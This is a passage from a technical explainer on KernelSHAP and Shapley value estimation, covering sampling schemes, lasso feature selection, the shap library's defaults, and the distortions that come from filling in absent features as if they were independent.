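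Permutation sampling can also be paired, by using a random order and its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich showed one advantage of this over paired KernelSHAP with a five-feature game in which features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, while the other three have more complicated interactions. A single order and its reverse gave the exact value for feature 1, −0.8153. Paired KernelSHAP with 100 random draws gave −0.8593, because the regression fits all the coefficients together, so noise from the other three features affects the estimate for feature 1.

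This does not make permutation sampling better overall. An order and its reverse together take 2M evaluations, whereas a pair of coalitions takes two. In a ten-feature example, Mayer and Wüthrich found KernelSHAP more accurate than permutation sampling once they accounted for the difference in evaluations.

### Drawing every coalition size equally often

Lundberg and Lee sampled coalitions in proportion to the kernel, a natural choice but not necessarily the best one. Musco and Witter's alternative, Leverage SHAP, uses leverage, a standard statistical measure of how strongly the fitted value at a data point depends on the observation at that point. Points with high leverage are the most important to include in a sample.

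For most regressions with 2^M rows, leverage would take far too long to compute. Here it has a simple formula. For a coalition of size s it is

$$k(M,s)\,\frac{s(M-s)}{M-1}=\frac{1}{\binom{M}{s}}.$$

All the coalitions of one size therefore have a combined leverage of 1, and sampling by leverage means drawing every size equally often. With ten features, the two methods draw each size with these probabilities:

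| Coalition size | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (and 9) | 19.6% | 11.1% |
| 2 (and 8) | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 (and 7) | 8.4% | 11.1% |
| 4 (and 6) | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 11.1% |

The regression still has to minimise the kernel-weighted error, so Leverage SHAP reweights the sampled subsets. With ten features, a sampled subset of one feature gets about 2.8 times the weight of a subset of five.

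Musco and Witter proved that the number of evaluations Leverage SHAP needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. To bring the weighted squared error of the fit within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, with a fixed probability of success, it needs on the order of

$$M\log M+\frac{M}{\varepsilon}$$

evaluations. The squared error of the attributions, relative to their own squared size, is then at most εγ, where γ measures how badly the additive model fits v. In the three-feature game γ is about 0.47. The result describes how the cost grows and leaves out constant factors, so it does not provide a number to enter into a program.

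Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets, using tree-based models because a faster algorithm can compute their exact Shapley values. On average, its error was about 50% lower than that of the optimised KernelSHAP in shap, the Python library that Lundberg and Lee released with their paper. On the communities dataset, with ten evaluations per feature, the mean relative squared error was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the shap version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP therefore came from pairing and avoiding repeated draws, which shap already did. The version of Leverage SHAP they tested also fixed the number of coalitions of each size in advance, and Musco and Witter say that their proof does not apply to it exactly as written.

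KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee for a limited number of evaluations until Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) provided one in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, as part of a theory that covers both methods. Their estimators also consistently outperformed the KernelSHAP library in tests on data such as the MNIST and CIFAR10 image collections.

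Liu and colleagues later found that on the order of M log⁴ M evaluations are enough to make their formula for the main part of the error reliable for KernelSHAP, and M log² M for Leverage SHAP. These are upper limits on what each method needs, so the difference does not prove that KernelSHAP needs more.

Both methods set their sampling scheme before computing any values of v. Liu and colleagues' EASE method first evaluates a small pilot sample, then uses the results to set how often to draw each kind of coalition. It had lower error than existing estimators for the same number of evaluations. *ShaplEIG* (2026) also moves away from fixed sampling probabilities and uses Bayesian experimental design to choose coalitions.

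### Repeated draws and noisy weights

When KernelSHAP draws the same coalition twice, it can reuse the value it has already computed, so the repeat needs no new model runs, but it doubles that coalition's weight in the regression. With few draws, how often each coalition appears depends heavily on chance, and coalitions of the same size can end up with quite different weights.

Olsen and Jullum replace the counts with their expected values. It might seem simpler to use the kernel weights, but that gives poor results unless the sample includes nearly all the coalitions. With ten features, the kernel gives a coalition of one feature 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. In a sample, though, each coalition of five also has to represent the many others of its size that never came up. The correct weight is the expected number of times that a coalition appears, given that it appears at least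 once. If p is its probability and L is the number of draws, this is

$$\frac{Lp}{1-(1-p)^L}.$$

With ten features and 100 draws, the formula gives about 2.3 for a coalition of one feature and 1.0 for a coalition of five, a far smaller ratio than 70 to 1. Olsen and Jullum use a version of this formula for paired draws. In their experiments, their best method needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the shap library to reach the same accuracy. They tested the method with conditional values, but it works equally well with marginal values because the weights depend only on the masks.

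Repeated draws also make it slow to collect a large sample of different coalitions. With twenty features, Olsen and Jullum needed about 81 million paired draws on average to collect all 1,048,576 coalitions. The shap library reduces this repetition by including every coalition of certain sizes without sampling. It starts with sizes 1 and M − 1 and works towards the middle, including a size if the remaining budget is large enough that each of its coalitions would be expected to come up at least once. It then samples from the remaining sizes. With this approach, collecting all the coalitions took about 2.3 million draws.

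For ten features and a budget of 100, the library includes all 20 coalitions of one or nine features. To also include all those of two or eight features, it would need a budget of about 268, so it samples the other 80 coalitions from sizes two to eight. Olsen and Jullum also found that version 0.46.0 did not pair coalitions containing exactly half of the features. They could not tell whether this was intentional. Their own variant pairs these coalitions.

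Aanes rules out repeats altogether by fixing the number of coalitions of each size in advance and drawing them without replacement. The results were about as accurate as those of shapr, which uses Olsen and Jullum's weights. This suggests that avoiding repeats adds little accuracy once the weights are stable, at least in the two cases Aanes tested. Musco and Witter similarly found that sampling without replacement made little difference with many features. With few features, it typically reduced the error by a factor of about 2, and by a factor of up to 10 when the sample included nearly every coalition.

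### The default budget

With M features, the shap library by default evaluates up to 2M + 2,048 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. For eleven features the limit is 2,070, enough to evaluate all 2,046 such coalitions. For twelve features the limit is 2,072, about half of the 4,094 coalitions. Under the rule above, the library then includes all 596 coalitions of one to three or nine to eleven features, and uses the remaining 1,476 draws to sample from the 3,498 coalitions in between. *Simple Kernel SHAP*, a notebook from the SHAP project, likewise describes the method as exact for small numbers of features and based on sampling for large ones.

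With the default budget and no penalty on the coefficients, an explanation of a model with eleven or fewer features therefore has no error from sampling coalitions. Any two runs with the same background data give identical attributions. If the attributions look wrong, evaluating more coalitions cannot help, because the hybrid points used to compute each v(S) stay the same.

The published accuracy figures for these methods also measure only sampling error. Musco and Witter, for example, treat the value function as fixed and measure how closely an estimator approximates the function's Shapley values.

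## The lasso penalty and what it sets to zero

Evaluating more coalitions reduces sampling error but takes more model runs. Another way to reduce this error is to assume that most features contribute nothing to the prediction and set their attributions to exactly zero. KernelSHAP software does this with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients.

### How the penalty produces zeros

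The lasso minimises the usual squared error plus a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, also called an l1 penalty:

$$\text{squared error}+\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{M}|\phi_j|.$$

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. For a single coefficient whose estimate without a penalty would be a, the lasso minimises (φ − a)² + α|φ|. As φ moves from zero towards a, the penalty grows by α per unit, while the squared error at first falls at a rate of 2|a|. If 2|a| is no larger than α, moving φ doesn't reduce the total, so the coefficient stays at zero. Otherwise the lasso shrinks the estimate towards zero by α/2. With α = 1, an estimate of 3 becomes 2.5 and an estimate of 0.4 becomes 0. A squared penalty, αφ², would instead halve both, to 1.5 and 0.2, and set neither to zero.

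Lundberg and Lee's theorem that the coefficients equal Shapley values requires a penalty of zero. Any penalty that changes the coefficients therefore makes them inexact, but it may also make them more stable when there are few coalitions.

A game with four features shows how the lasso penalty can help. Suppose v(S) is 6 whenever feature 1 is known and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley values are 6, 0, 0 and 0. The sample contains only {1, 2} and {1, 3}, both with a value of 6. Together with the required total of 6, that makes three equations for four unknowns, and every set of attributions of the form (6 − t, t, t, −t) satisfies them. Minimizing the sum of absolute values gives t = 0, the correct answer. Minimizing the sum of squares, another common way to choose among the solutions, gives 4.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5.

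The lasso helps when few features matter, but it can mislead when many do. Suppose now that each of the four features adds 1.5. The same two coalitions have a value of 3 each, and the solutions have the form (x, 3 − x, 3 − x, x). The sum of absolute values is 6 for every x from 0 to 3, so the lasso penalty is the same for the correct answer as for (3, 0, 0, 3). Minimizing the sum of squares gives the correct answer, 1.5 for every feature.

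### Selecting features, then refitting

The lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, as when 3 became 2.5. Lundberg and Lee avoid this with what they call a debiased lasso, and the documentation of SHAP uses the same name for the library's procedure:

1. Run the penalised regression and note which features have nonzero coefficients.
2. Discard the values of those coefficients and fit the selected features again without a penalty, requiring them to add up to the full total.
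3. Give every other feature an attribution of zero.

Statisticians also use the name "debiased lasso" for a different method, which corrects all the coefficients and doesn't leave the rest at zero.

The refit removes the shrinkage but cannot bring back a feature that the first step dropped. Because the total is fixed, the dropped feature's credit has to go somewhere. If the regression includes every coalition, the result has a simple form. Let D be the sum of the Shapley values of the dropped features and r the number of features kept. Each kept feature then receives

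$$\hat\phi_j=\phi_j+\frac{D}{r}.$$

This follows from the symmetry of the Shapley kernel. Among coefficients that add up to the required total, the weighted squared error depends only on the sum of their squared distances from the Shapley values. When some coefficients must be zero, that sum is smallest if the Shapley values of those features are split equally among the remaining features.

In the earlier three-feature game, the Shapley values were 5.5, 2 and 1.5. Dropping feature 3 changes them to 6.25, 2.75 and 0. Feature 3 added value only in combination with feature 1, yet half of its credit goes to feature 2.

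### A tree with ten features and a tree with three

Lundberg and Lee tested the debiased lasso on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its input features and one that used only 3 of 100. For each tree, they explained a single input and tracked the estimated attribution of one feature as the number of model evaluations increased. They repeated the estimate 200 times at each sample size and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles, alongside results from LIME and from Shapley sampling, which estimates each feature's attribution separately.

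KernelSHAP reached accurate estimates with fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling, especially, according to Lundberg and Lee, with regularisation (a penalty). LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

The second tree is close to an ideal case for the lasso because 97 of its 100 features have no effect. Once the first step has found the other three, the refit has only two free coefficients, since all three must add up to a fixed total. The plot does not include KernelSHAP without the penalty, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the lasso and how much from fitting all the features together. In neither tree do dozens of features have small effects of similar size, so that case remains untested here.

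### The l1_reg settings

In the shap library, the argument l1_reg controls the selection. The documentation lists these options:

| Setting | Features that the first step selects |
|---|---|
| "num_features(10)" | a fixed number, here ten |
| "aic" or "bic" | the set with the best score on a statistical criterion |
| a number | those with nonzero coefficients in a lasso with that α |
| "auto" (deprecated) | chosen by AIC if the sample covers less than 20% of coalitions, otherwise all features |

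Red Hat's *Compare the three regularization choices in original repo*, a task from its work on SHAP, lists the routines behind these options as LARS Path, LassoLarsIC and Lasso. LARS stands for least angle regression, which adds features one at a time. According to RAPIDS's *Lars*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's GPU software, the algorithm starts with all coefficients at zero and selects the column most strongly correlated with what the model has yet to explain. It increases that coefficient until a second column is equally correlated with the remainder, then moves both coefficients together until a third column is equally correlated, and so on. In this basic form no feature is removed once added, so stopping after ten steps selects ten features.

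The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) balance the fit against the number of features. AIC adds a penalty of 2 per feature. BIC adds the natural logarithm of the number of observations, about 7.6 for 2,000 coalitions, so it tends to select fewer features. Both criteria treat whatever the regression fails to fit as random noise, but with a fixed background dataset, this unexplained part comes from interactions between features. When the model being explained has strong interactions, the criteria therefore count them as noise and can drop features that have real but modest effects.

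The effect of a fixed α depends on the units of the model's output. If one model predicts bicycle rentals and another predicts the same rentals in thousands, the second needs an α one thousandth as large to select the same features.

### The change of default

For years the default was "auto". The output of a tutorial by Contextual AI, an open-source explanation library, still contains an old shap warning that "num_features(10)" would replace it in version 0.29. According to the SHAP documentation, the change came in version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to 5 March 2025. The notes for that version list one breaking change, which concerns a bar plot. They do not mention the new default, although it could change the attributions that the same code produces after an upgrade.

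The size of the difference depends on the number of features. With the default budget of 2M + 2,048 evaluations, the two settings work out as follows:

| Features | Share of coalitions evaluated | "auto" | "num_features(10)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all | no selection | room for all 10 |
| 11 | all | no selection | drops 1 |
| 13 | 25% | no selection | drops 3 |
| 14 | 13% | AIC decides | drops 4 |
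| 30 | 0.0002% | AIC decides | drops 20 |

Other packages handle the penalty differently. Alibi, an explanation library built on shap, lists "auto" as the default on its *KernelSHAP* page, and RAPIDS's version of KernelSHAP has the same default. ModelOriented's R package has no penalty setting. Two people who explain the same prediction with the same background data can therefore get different numbers of nonzero attributions just because they use different software.

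### Thirty features of similar effect

Suppose a model has 30 features whose Shapley values are all close to 1 and add up to 30. The new default keeps 10 features. The 20 dropped features had a combined credit of about 20, so each kept feature's attribution rises by about 2, to about 3. The explanation then shows 10 important features and 20 irrelevant ones, although all 30 contributed about equally.

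The attributions still add up to 30, but they violate symmetry because two features with the same effect can receive 3 and 0. When effects are this similar, the random choice of coalitions largely determines which ten features the lasso keeps, so a second run may keep a different ten.

The default sample is large enough to do without the penalty. For 30 features, the default budget is 2,108 evaluations, and the regression has only 29 free coefficients. Even with 100 features, there are more than 20 evaluations per coefficient. The case for a penalty is stronger with images. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain predictions for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The default budget would provide fewer than five evaluations per pixel, but the default penalty would leave at most ten pixels with any attribution.

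Feature selection can set a feature's estimate to zero even when KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition. According to the documentation, only "auto" turns the selection off once the sample covers enough coalitions. With eleven features, the default number of samples covers every coalition, but the default "num_features(10)" setting still drops one feature. If each feature has a Shapley value of about 1, ten of them get estimates of about 1.1 and the last gets 0. The claim in a SHAP notebook that the method is exact for small numbers of features therefore holds under the current default only for up to ten features.

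The dropped feature need not be the least important. Suppose ten of the eleven features have Shapley values close to 1, the other has −1.5, and the coalition values are additive. The total is then 8.5. In the first step of least angle regression, each feature's score is proportional to its own Shapley value plus a positive multiple of the total. The total enters because the kernel gives more weight to very small and very large coalitions, in which most features are absent or present together, so the mask columns are correlated. This term raises the scores of the ten positive features and counteracts the negative feature's own value. The ten are nearly tied and enter one after another, using up all ten steps. The refit gives each of them about 0.85 and gives zero to the negative feature, which had the largest effect and was the only one that lowered the prediction.

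Users can avoid this by setting the limit to the number of features, for example "num_features(30)" when there are 30. Alibi's page also lists 0 and False as values that turn the penalty off. Without the penalty, the regression estimates a value for every feature, with the ordinary sampling error.

### Correlated features and the columns of the regression

In an ordinary regression that predicts walking speed from height and weight, the two columns of data rise and fall together. This problem, called collinearity, makes their effects hard to separate, and the lasso often keeps one column and drops the other more or less arbitrarily. KernelSHAP's regression does not inherit this collinearity, because its columns contain no heights or weights. The column for height contains a 1 for each coalition in which height is known and a 0 for each in which it is absent.

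How closely two of these columns are related depends only on how the algorithm draws coalitions, which is why Covert and Lee could calculate the matrix A without running the model. Each feature appears in half of all draws. Writing H for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), two features appear together with probability

$$\frac12-\frac{1}{2H},$$

which makes the correlation between their columns 1 − 2/H. With ten features this is 0.29, and with 30 it is 0.50. Height and weight have the same value as any other pair, whether their correlation in the data is 0 or 0.99.

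These correlations never reach 1, so the full regression always has a unique solution. A small sample of coalitions can still fail to separate two features, for instance if every coalition in it contains both or neither. Drawing more coalitions fixes this problem, which is no more likely for height and weight than for two unrelated features.

Dependence between features can affect the attributions only through the values v(S) that the regression fits. For example, under the conditional value function, height can receive enough credit for the lasso to keep it even if the walking-speed model ignores height.

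Errors in v(S) affect the selection in the same way. If the model returns an extreme speed for the two-metre person who weighs 48 kg, that output can affect whether the explanation keeps height among its ten features.

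## Filling in absent features as if they were independent

Treating the absent features as independent of the known ones changes what v(S) measures, which matters even if the model is accurate for every input. It also makes the model predict for combinations of values that did not appear in its training data, where its output may be little better than a guess.

### Where the assumption enters

Written as an integral, the conditional value function is

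$$v(S)=\int f(x^*_S,x_{\bar S})\;p(x_{\bar S}\mid x^*_S)\;dx_{\bar S}.$$

The density p(x_S̄ | x\*_S) is seldom available, and it differs for each coalition and explained instance. Lundberg and Lee therefore replace it with the marginal density p(x_S̄). They do this in one line of their derivation, with an approximation sign and the comment "assume feature independence".

A small background sample adds random error, which more rows reduce. But with more rows, the average converges to the marginal value, not the conditional one.

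The empty and full coalitions are unaffected, because the empty coalition uses whole background rows, which are real cases, and the full coalition uses x\* itself. Both definitions therefore give the same average prediction and the same total to divide, and differ only in how they divide it.

Lundberg and Lee's second, optional shortcut is to assume that the model is linear. The absent features can then take their average values, so each coalition needs only one model run. If the model is not linear, this adds another error to the error from the first shortcut.

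The switch from the conditional to the marginal distribution is easy to overlook. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) defines v(S) with a conditional expectation, then explains it as the expected output when the remaining features "vary according to their background distribution". That explanation describes the marginal expectation, which generally differs from the conditional one unless the features are independent.

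### How heavily an implausible point counts

Molnar (2025) describes the result as "too much weight on unlikely data points" in the list of limitations in the *SHAP* chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Earlier in the chapter, Molnar writes more cautiously that the estimation "potentially puts weight on unlikely instances". Neither passage gives a number. KernelSHAP's average counts all hybrid points equally, so "too much" must be relative to another weighting, most naturally the weight that the same point would have in the conditional average.

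That comparison is a ratio of two densities:

$$w(x_{\bar S})=\frac{p(x_{\bar S})}{p(x_{\bar S}\mid x^*_S)}=\frac{p(x^*_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})}{p(x^*_S,\,x_{\bar S})}.$$

The second form shows how much more common the combination would be if its two parts were independent. A ratio of 1 means the point gets the same weight as in the conditional average, and a ratio of 100 means it gets a hundred times that weight.

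Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are jointly normal, each with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. We know that x₁ = 2, but x₂ is absent. Among real cases with x₁ = 2, x₂ has an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or a standard deviation of about 0.44. These values follow from the general formulas that Aas and colleagues give for normal data. KernelSHAP instead draws x₂ from its full distribution, with average 0 and standard deviation 1.

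| Fill-in value of x₂ | Marginal density | Conditional density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.242 | 0.000000001 | 240 million |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.00018 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.170 | 1.4 |
| 1.8 | 0.079 | 0.915 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.2 |

The value −1 is ordinary for x₂, only one standard deviation below average, but it is almost impossible together with x₁ = 2. The point (2, −1) has a Mahalanobis distance of 6.7, and only about one real case in seven billion would lie that far out. KernelSHAP still draws values near −1 about as often as values near 1, and it gives the values near −1 about 240 million times their weight in the conditional average.

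Plausible points also get too little weight. When x₁ = 2, the most likely value of x₂ is 1.8, but filling in x₂ independently gives that value only about a twelfth of the weight it has in the conditional distribution. Of the real cases with x₁ = 2, 95% have an x₂ between 0.95 and 2.65. Only about 17% of fill-in values fall in that range, so the other 83% produce hybrid points that describe rare or practically nonexistent cases.

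The ratio rises steeply with the correlation. For the same point, (2, −1), it is about 8 at a correlation of 0.5, about 120 at 0.7 and about 240 million at 0.9. For combinations that cannot occur, the ratio has no finite value. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

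Whether a huge ratio makes the attribution wrong depends on what the model returns at these points. If the model ignores x₂, it returns the same output at (2, −1) as at (2, 1.8), so drawing (2, −1) too often does no harm.

### A model that multiplies two features

For the same two features, the model f = x₁x₂ predicts 2 at the explained instance (2, 1). The features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the average prediction equals their correlation, 0.9. The attributions must therefore add up to 2 − 0.9 = 1.1.

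| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| x₁ = 2 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

With two features there are only two orders to average over. The marginal values give

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0-0.9)+\tfrac12(2-0)=0.55,$$

and the same for x₂. The conditional values give

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(3.6-0.9)+\tfrac12(2-0.9)=1.90,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9-0.9)+\tfrac12(2-3.6)=-0.80.$$

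Both pairs add up to 1.1, but the two features contribute equally only in the marginal version. In the conditional version, x₁ raises the prediction a lot and x₂ lowers it, because a case with x₁ = 2 would normally have an x₂ of about 1.8, and this one has only 1.

The difference comes almost entirely from the row in which only x₁ is known. Half of the fill-in values drawn from the marginal distribution of x₂ are negative, so half of the hybrid points have a negative product, and these cancel the positive products. Among real cases with x₁ = 2, only about one in 55,000 has a negative x₂.

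The marginal value of that coalition would be 0 for any value of x₁, not just 2, so the expected prediction always drops from 0.9 to 0 when x₁ becomes known first. The drop gives no information about this instance. It occurs because the hybrid points break the pairing between the two features' values in the background rows.

The two sets of attributions differ because they are answers to different questions, and which question is better is a separate matter. Sampling error plays no part in the difference. Neither does extrapolation error, which a fitted model makes when it predicts away from the data. The function is x₁x₂ everywhere, so its output of −2 at the point (2, −1) is correct.

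The shortcut of replacing absent features with their average values gives 0 for every coalition except the full one, so each feature gets an attribution of 1. These attributions add up to 2 instead of 1.1 because the shortcut uses the model's output at the average point, 0, in place of its average output.

### A linear model with two features

A linear model is the gentlest case for KernelSHAP. Suppose f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the features again have average 0, standard deviation 1 and a joint normal distribution, now with any correlation ρ. Under the marginal definition, the absent feature contributes its coefficient times its average, which is zero. The attributions are then simply

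$$\phi_1^{\text{marg}}=b_1x_1,\qquad \phi_2^{\text{marg}}=b_2x_2,$$

in line with the formula that Lundberg and Lee give for linear models.

Under the conditional definition, the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is ρx₁, and the expected value of x₁ given x₂ is ρx₂. The coalition values are

$$v(\{1\})=b_1x_1+\rho\,b_2x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=b_2x_2+\rho\,b_1x_2.$$

The empty coalition has a value of 0 and the full one has b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. Averaging the two orders for feature 1 gives

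$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12\bigl(b_1x_1+\rho b_2x_1\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(b_1x_1-\rho b_1x_2\bigr),$$

and subtracting the marginal attribution leaves

$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}}-\phi_1^{\text{marg}}=\tfrac12\,\rho\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2).$$

The difference for feature 2 is the same with the opposite sign, as it has to be when the total is fixed.

The b₂x₁ term in the bracket credits x₁ with part of the effect of x₂, because knowing x₁ also gives us information about x₂. The b₁x₂ term similarly gives x₂ part of the effect of x₁. For f = x₁ + x₂ at the point (2, 1) with ρ = 0.9, the marginal attributions are 2 and 1, and the conditional ones are 2.45 and 0.55. If the model ignores x₂, so that f = x₁, the marginal attributions are 2 and 0, and the conditional ones are 1.55 and 0.45.

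A linear function behaves the same way everywhere, so none of this comes from odd outputs at implausible points. In the published version of their paper, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) warn that explanations may be very misleading because Shapley values include unrealistic data instances when features are correlated. The linear case shows that these instances can change the attributions without producing strange outputs, just by shifting the average fill-in value, here from 1.8 to 0.

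The formula also shows that the two versions can agree when the features are dependent. With equal coefficients, the difference is zero for any instance with x₁ = x₂, however high the correlation, because the credit each feature gains from the other cancels. This holds even if most of the hybrid points are implausible. Sarpong and Commey's claim that the two value functions yield different Shapley values in every case except mutual independence is therefore too strong.

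For the same reason, a higher correlation does not always mean a larger difference. If both coefficients are 1, the average size of the difference over all real cases is

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}.$$

The difference is 0.03 at a correlation of 0.05, peaks at 0.22 when the correlation is two thirds, and falls to 0.06 at 0.99, where x₁ and x₂ are almost equal in nearly every real case. The average size of a marginal attribution in this model is 0.80, so the peak difference is more than a quarter of that. If the model ignores x₂, no cancellation occurs, so the difference keeps growing with the correlation.

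Aas and colleagues measured the effect in a similar setting. They fitted a linear model to three normally distributed features with equal correlations and explained 1,000 test cases. With only three features, they could run the regression on all eight coalitions, which avoided sampling error. The original KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but once the correlation exceeded 0.05, every method that tried to account for dependence was more accurate.

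Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley values as the truth, so KernelSHAP's "error" in this test is mostly the gap between the conditional and independence-based definitions. That gap is small at a correlation of 0.05. The other methods were already closer to the conditional values at that point, but this doesn't mean that KernelSHAP's attributions were badly off.

### When the model has to extrapolate

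Training data does not constrain a real model's predictions in regions the data doesn't cover. The clearest experiments on this problem use permutation importance, which measures how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's column and recording how much the prediction error grows. A shuffled row combines one row's value for the feature with another row's values for everything else. KernelSHAP creates the same kind of point for a coalition that lacks just one feature.

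Hooker and colleagues distinguish two effects of shuffling correlated features. The first occurs even when the function is known, because shuffling treats each feature as if it could change alone. They call this effect inescapable and say that whether it is acceptable depends on the application. The second, extrapolation error, occurs only when the function is an estimate.

To isolate extrapolation error, they generated data from a linear formula, so the right ranking of the features was known. The ten features were each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Features 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, feature 6 had no effect, and features 7 to 10 had coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were independent except the first two, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. They fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a small neural network and a linear model to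 2,000 observations, and repeated this many times.

With independent features, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for all three models. At a correlation of 0.9, it ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5 for the forest and the network, although all five have the same coefficient. It often ranked them above feature 9 too, which has a larger coefficient. The ranking for the linear model was still correct, so correlation distorted the ranking only when the model was flexible.

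In a second version, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of features 1 and 2 to 0.8 and varied the correlation and the number of observations, from 100 to 5,000. Larger samples eliminated the excess importance when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, because even 5,000 observations include hardly any cases in the empty corners.

A simpler experiment shows why forests go wrong. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, x₂ had no effect, and the two features again had a correlation parameter of 0.9. Hooker and colleagues trained forests on 200 points, which lay in a band along the diagonal of the unit square. The forests' predictions depended almost only on x₁ inside the band, as they should, but also depended on x₂ outside it. The shuffled points were spread across the whole square, so many of them landed where the forests were wrong.

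This happens because a decision tree divides the input space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each one. The point (0.9, 0.1) is in a corner with no data, so its rectangle has to extend until it includes some training points. If it extends upwards, it reaches cases with x₁ near 0.9, and the tree correctly predicts about 0.9. If it extends to the left, it reaches cases where both features are near 0.1, and the tree predicts about 0.1. If half the trees do each, the forest predicts 0.5. Moving from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1) then lowers the prediction by 0.4, although x₂ has no effect on the outcome.

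Neural networks failed in a less regular way. Across 100 networks trained on this kind of data, the predictions varied much more outside the band than inside it. A single network can therefore predict far too high or far too low in a corner with no data, and we can't tell which from the training data.

The first version of *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) also includes real data on hourly bicycle rentals. Ordinary permutation importance ranked temperature as important for a random forest. When Hooker and Mentch shuffled temperature and then trained a new forest, temperature came out as quite unimportant. This comparison is weaker evidence of extrapolation than the simulations, because a new forest can recover much of the information in temperature from related features such as the season. Temperature's importance score would therefore fall even if the first forest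 had made no errors on points unlike its training data.

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, found similar inflation in random forests. In one example, two features were dependent but uncorrelated, so checking correlations would not have revealed the problem. The features were the sine and cosine of a random angle, so every real data point lay on a circle. The outcome was the sum of these two features, six independent ones and some noise. Permutation importance gave the sine and cosine much higher scores than did conditional permutation importance, a variant that takes the other features into account when it shuffles.

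Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the truth, which mixes the two effects that Hooker and colleagues separate. In another of Foote and Krizanc's simulations, two features have a correlation of 0.75. A formula from Hooker and Mentch implies that, even for a perfectly fitted linear model, the conditional score of such a feature would be only 44% of the ordinary one. Much of the gap in that simulation could therefore come from the definitions alone.

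This problem does not arise on the circle. Given the cosine, the sine has two equally likely values, one positive and one negative, and its remaining variance is on average as large as its full variance. A perfectly fitted linear model would get the same score from both measures. The gap that Foote and Krizanc found most likely comes from the forest's behaviour at points off the circle.

### From permutation importance to KernelSHAP

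None of these experiments measured KernelSHAP. Hooker and colleagues mention Shapley values only briefly, saying that some implementations share the same structure and can mislead in similar ways. The mechanism carries over because KernelSHAP runs the model on the same kind of points, but the size of the effect may differ. Permutation importance with squared errors tends to grow whether a prediction off the data is too high or too low. KernelSHAP averages the outputs themselves, so errors partly cancel unless most go in the same direction, as the forest's do in a given corner.

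KernelSHAP also creates more varied hybrid points than shuffling a single column does. With ten features, a coalition of five takes five values from the explained instance and the other five from a background row, which breaks every dependence between the two groups of features.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that features x₁ and x₂ are equal in every real case and average 0. The models f = x₁ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 then make identical predictions for all such cases. For the instance (2, 2), KernelSHAP attributes 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂ under f, but 1 to each under g. The conditional version attributes 1 to each feature for both models, because either feature's value determines the other's.

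In the second experiment, the data came from a function like f, but the forests behaved more like g in the empty corners. KernelSHAP would attribute part of that behaviour to x₂. A model's behaviour away from the data can make such explanations misrepresent what the model does on real cases.

Biccari and colleagues proved that if the outputs of two models never differ by more than some amount on the data, their attributions differ by at most twice that amount. The proof relies on the conditional definition, and the guarantee does not carry over to KernelSHAP's marginal values. For example, f and g have identical outputs on the data, but KernelSHAP's attributions for them differ by 1 for each feature.

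## Explaining an outlying instance

KernelSHAP evaluates the model on a larger share of implausible hybrid points when the instance being explained is farther from the centre of the data. Its explanations of unusual cases therefore rely most on the model's behaviour in regions with little or no data.

### Two ways to be unusual

A man who is 200 cm tall and weighs 98 kg is extreme in both height and weight, but his weight is about what we would expect for his height. A man of the same height who weighs 48 kg does not fit the usual relation between height and weight. Both are outlying instances, but filling in missing features affects them differently.

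As in the previous section, the two features are normally distributed with average 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (3, 3) has unusually high values that fit the correlation, while (2, −2) pairs a high value with a low one, which goes against it.

| Instance | Mahalanobis distance | Real cases at least as far out |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3.1 | about 1 in 114 |
| (2, −2) | 8.9 | about 1 in 200 million billion |

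Suppose only x₁ is known, so KernelSHAP draws x₂ from its full distribution. By Mahalanobis distance, more than 99% of the hybrid points for (3, 3) are farther from the centre than the instance itself, while about 98% of those for (2, −2) are closer. An instance that breaks the correlation is usually the least plausible input in the calculation.

### Moving out along the correlation

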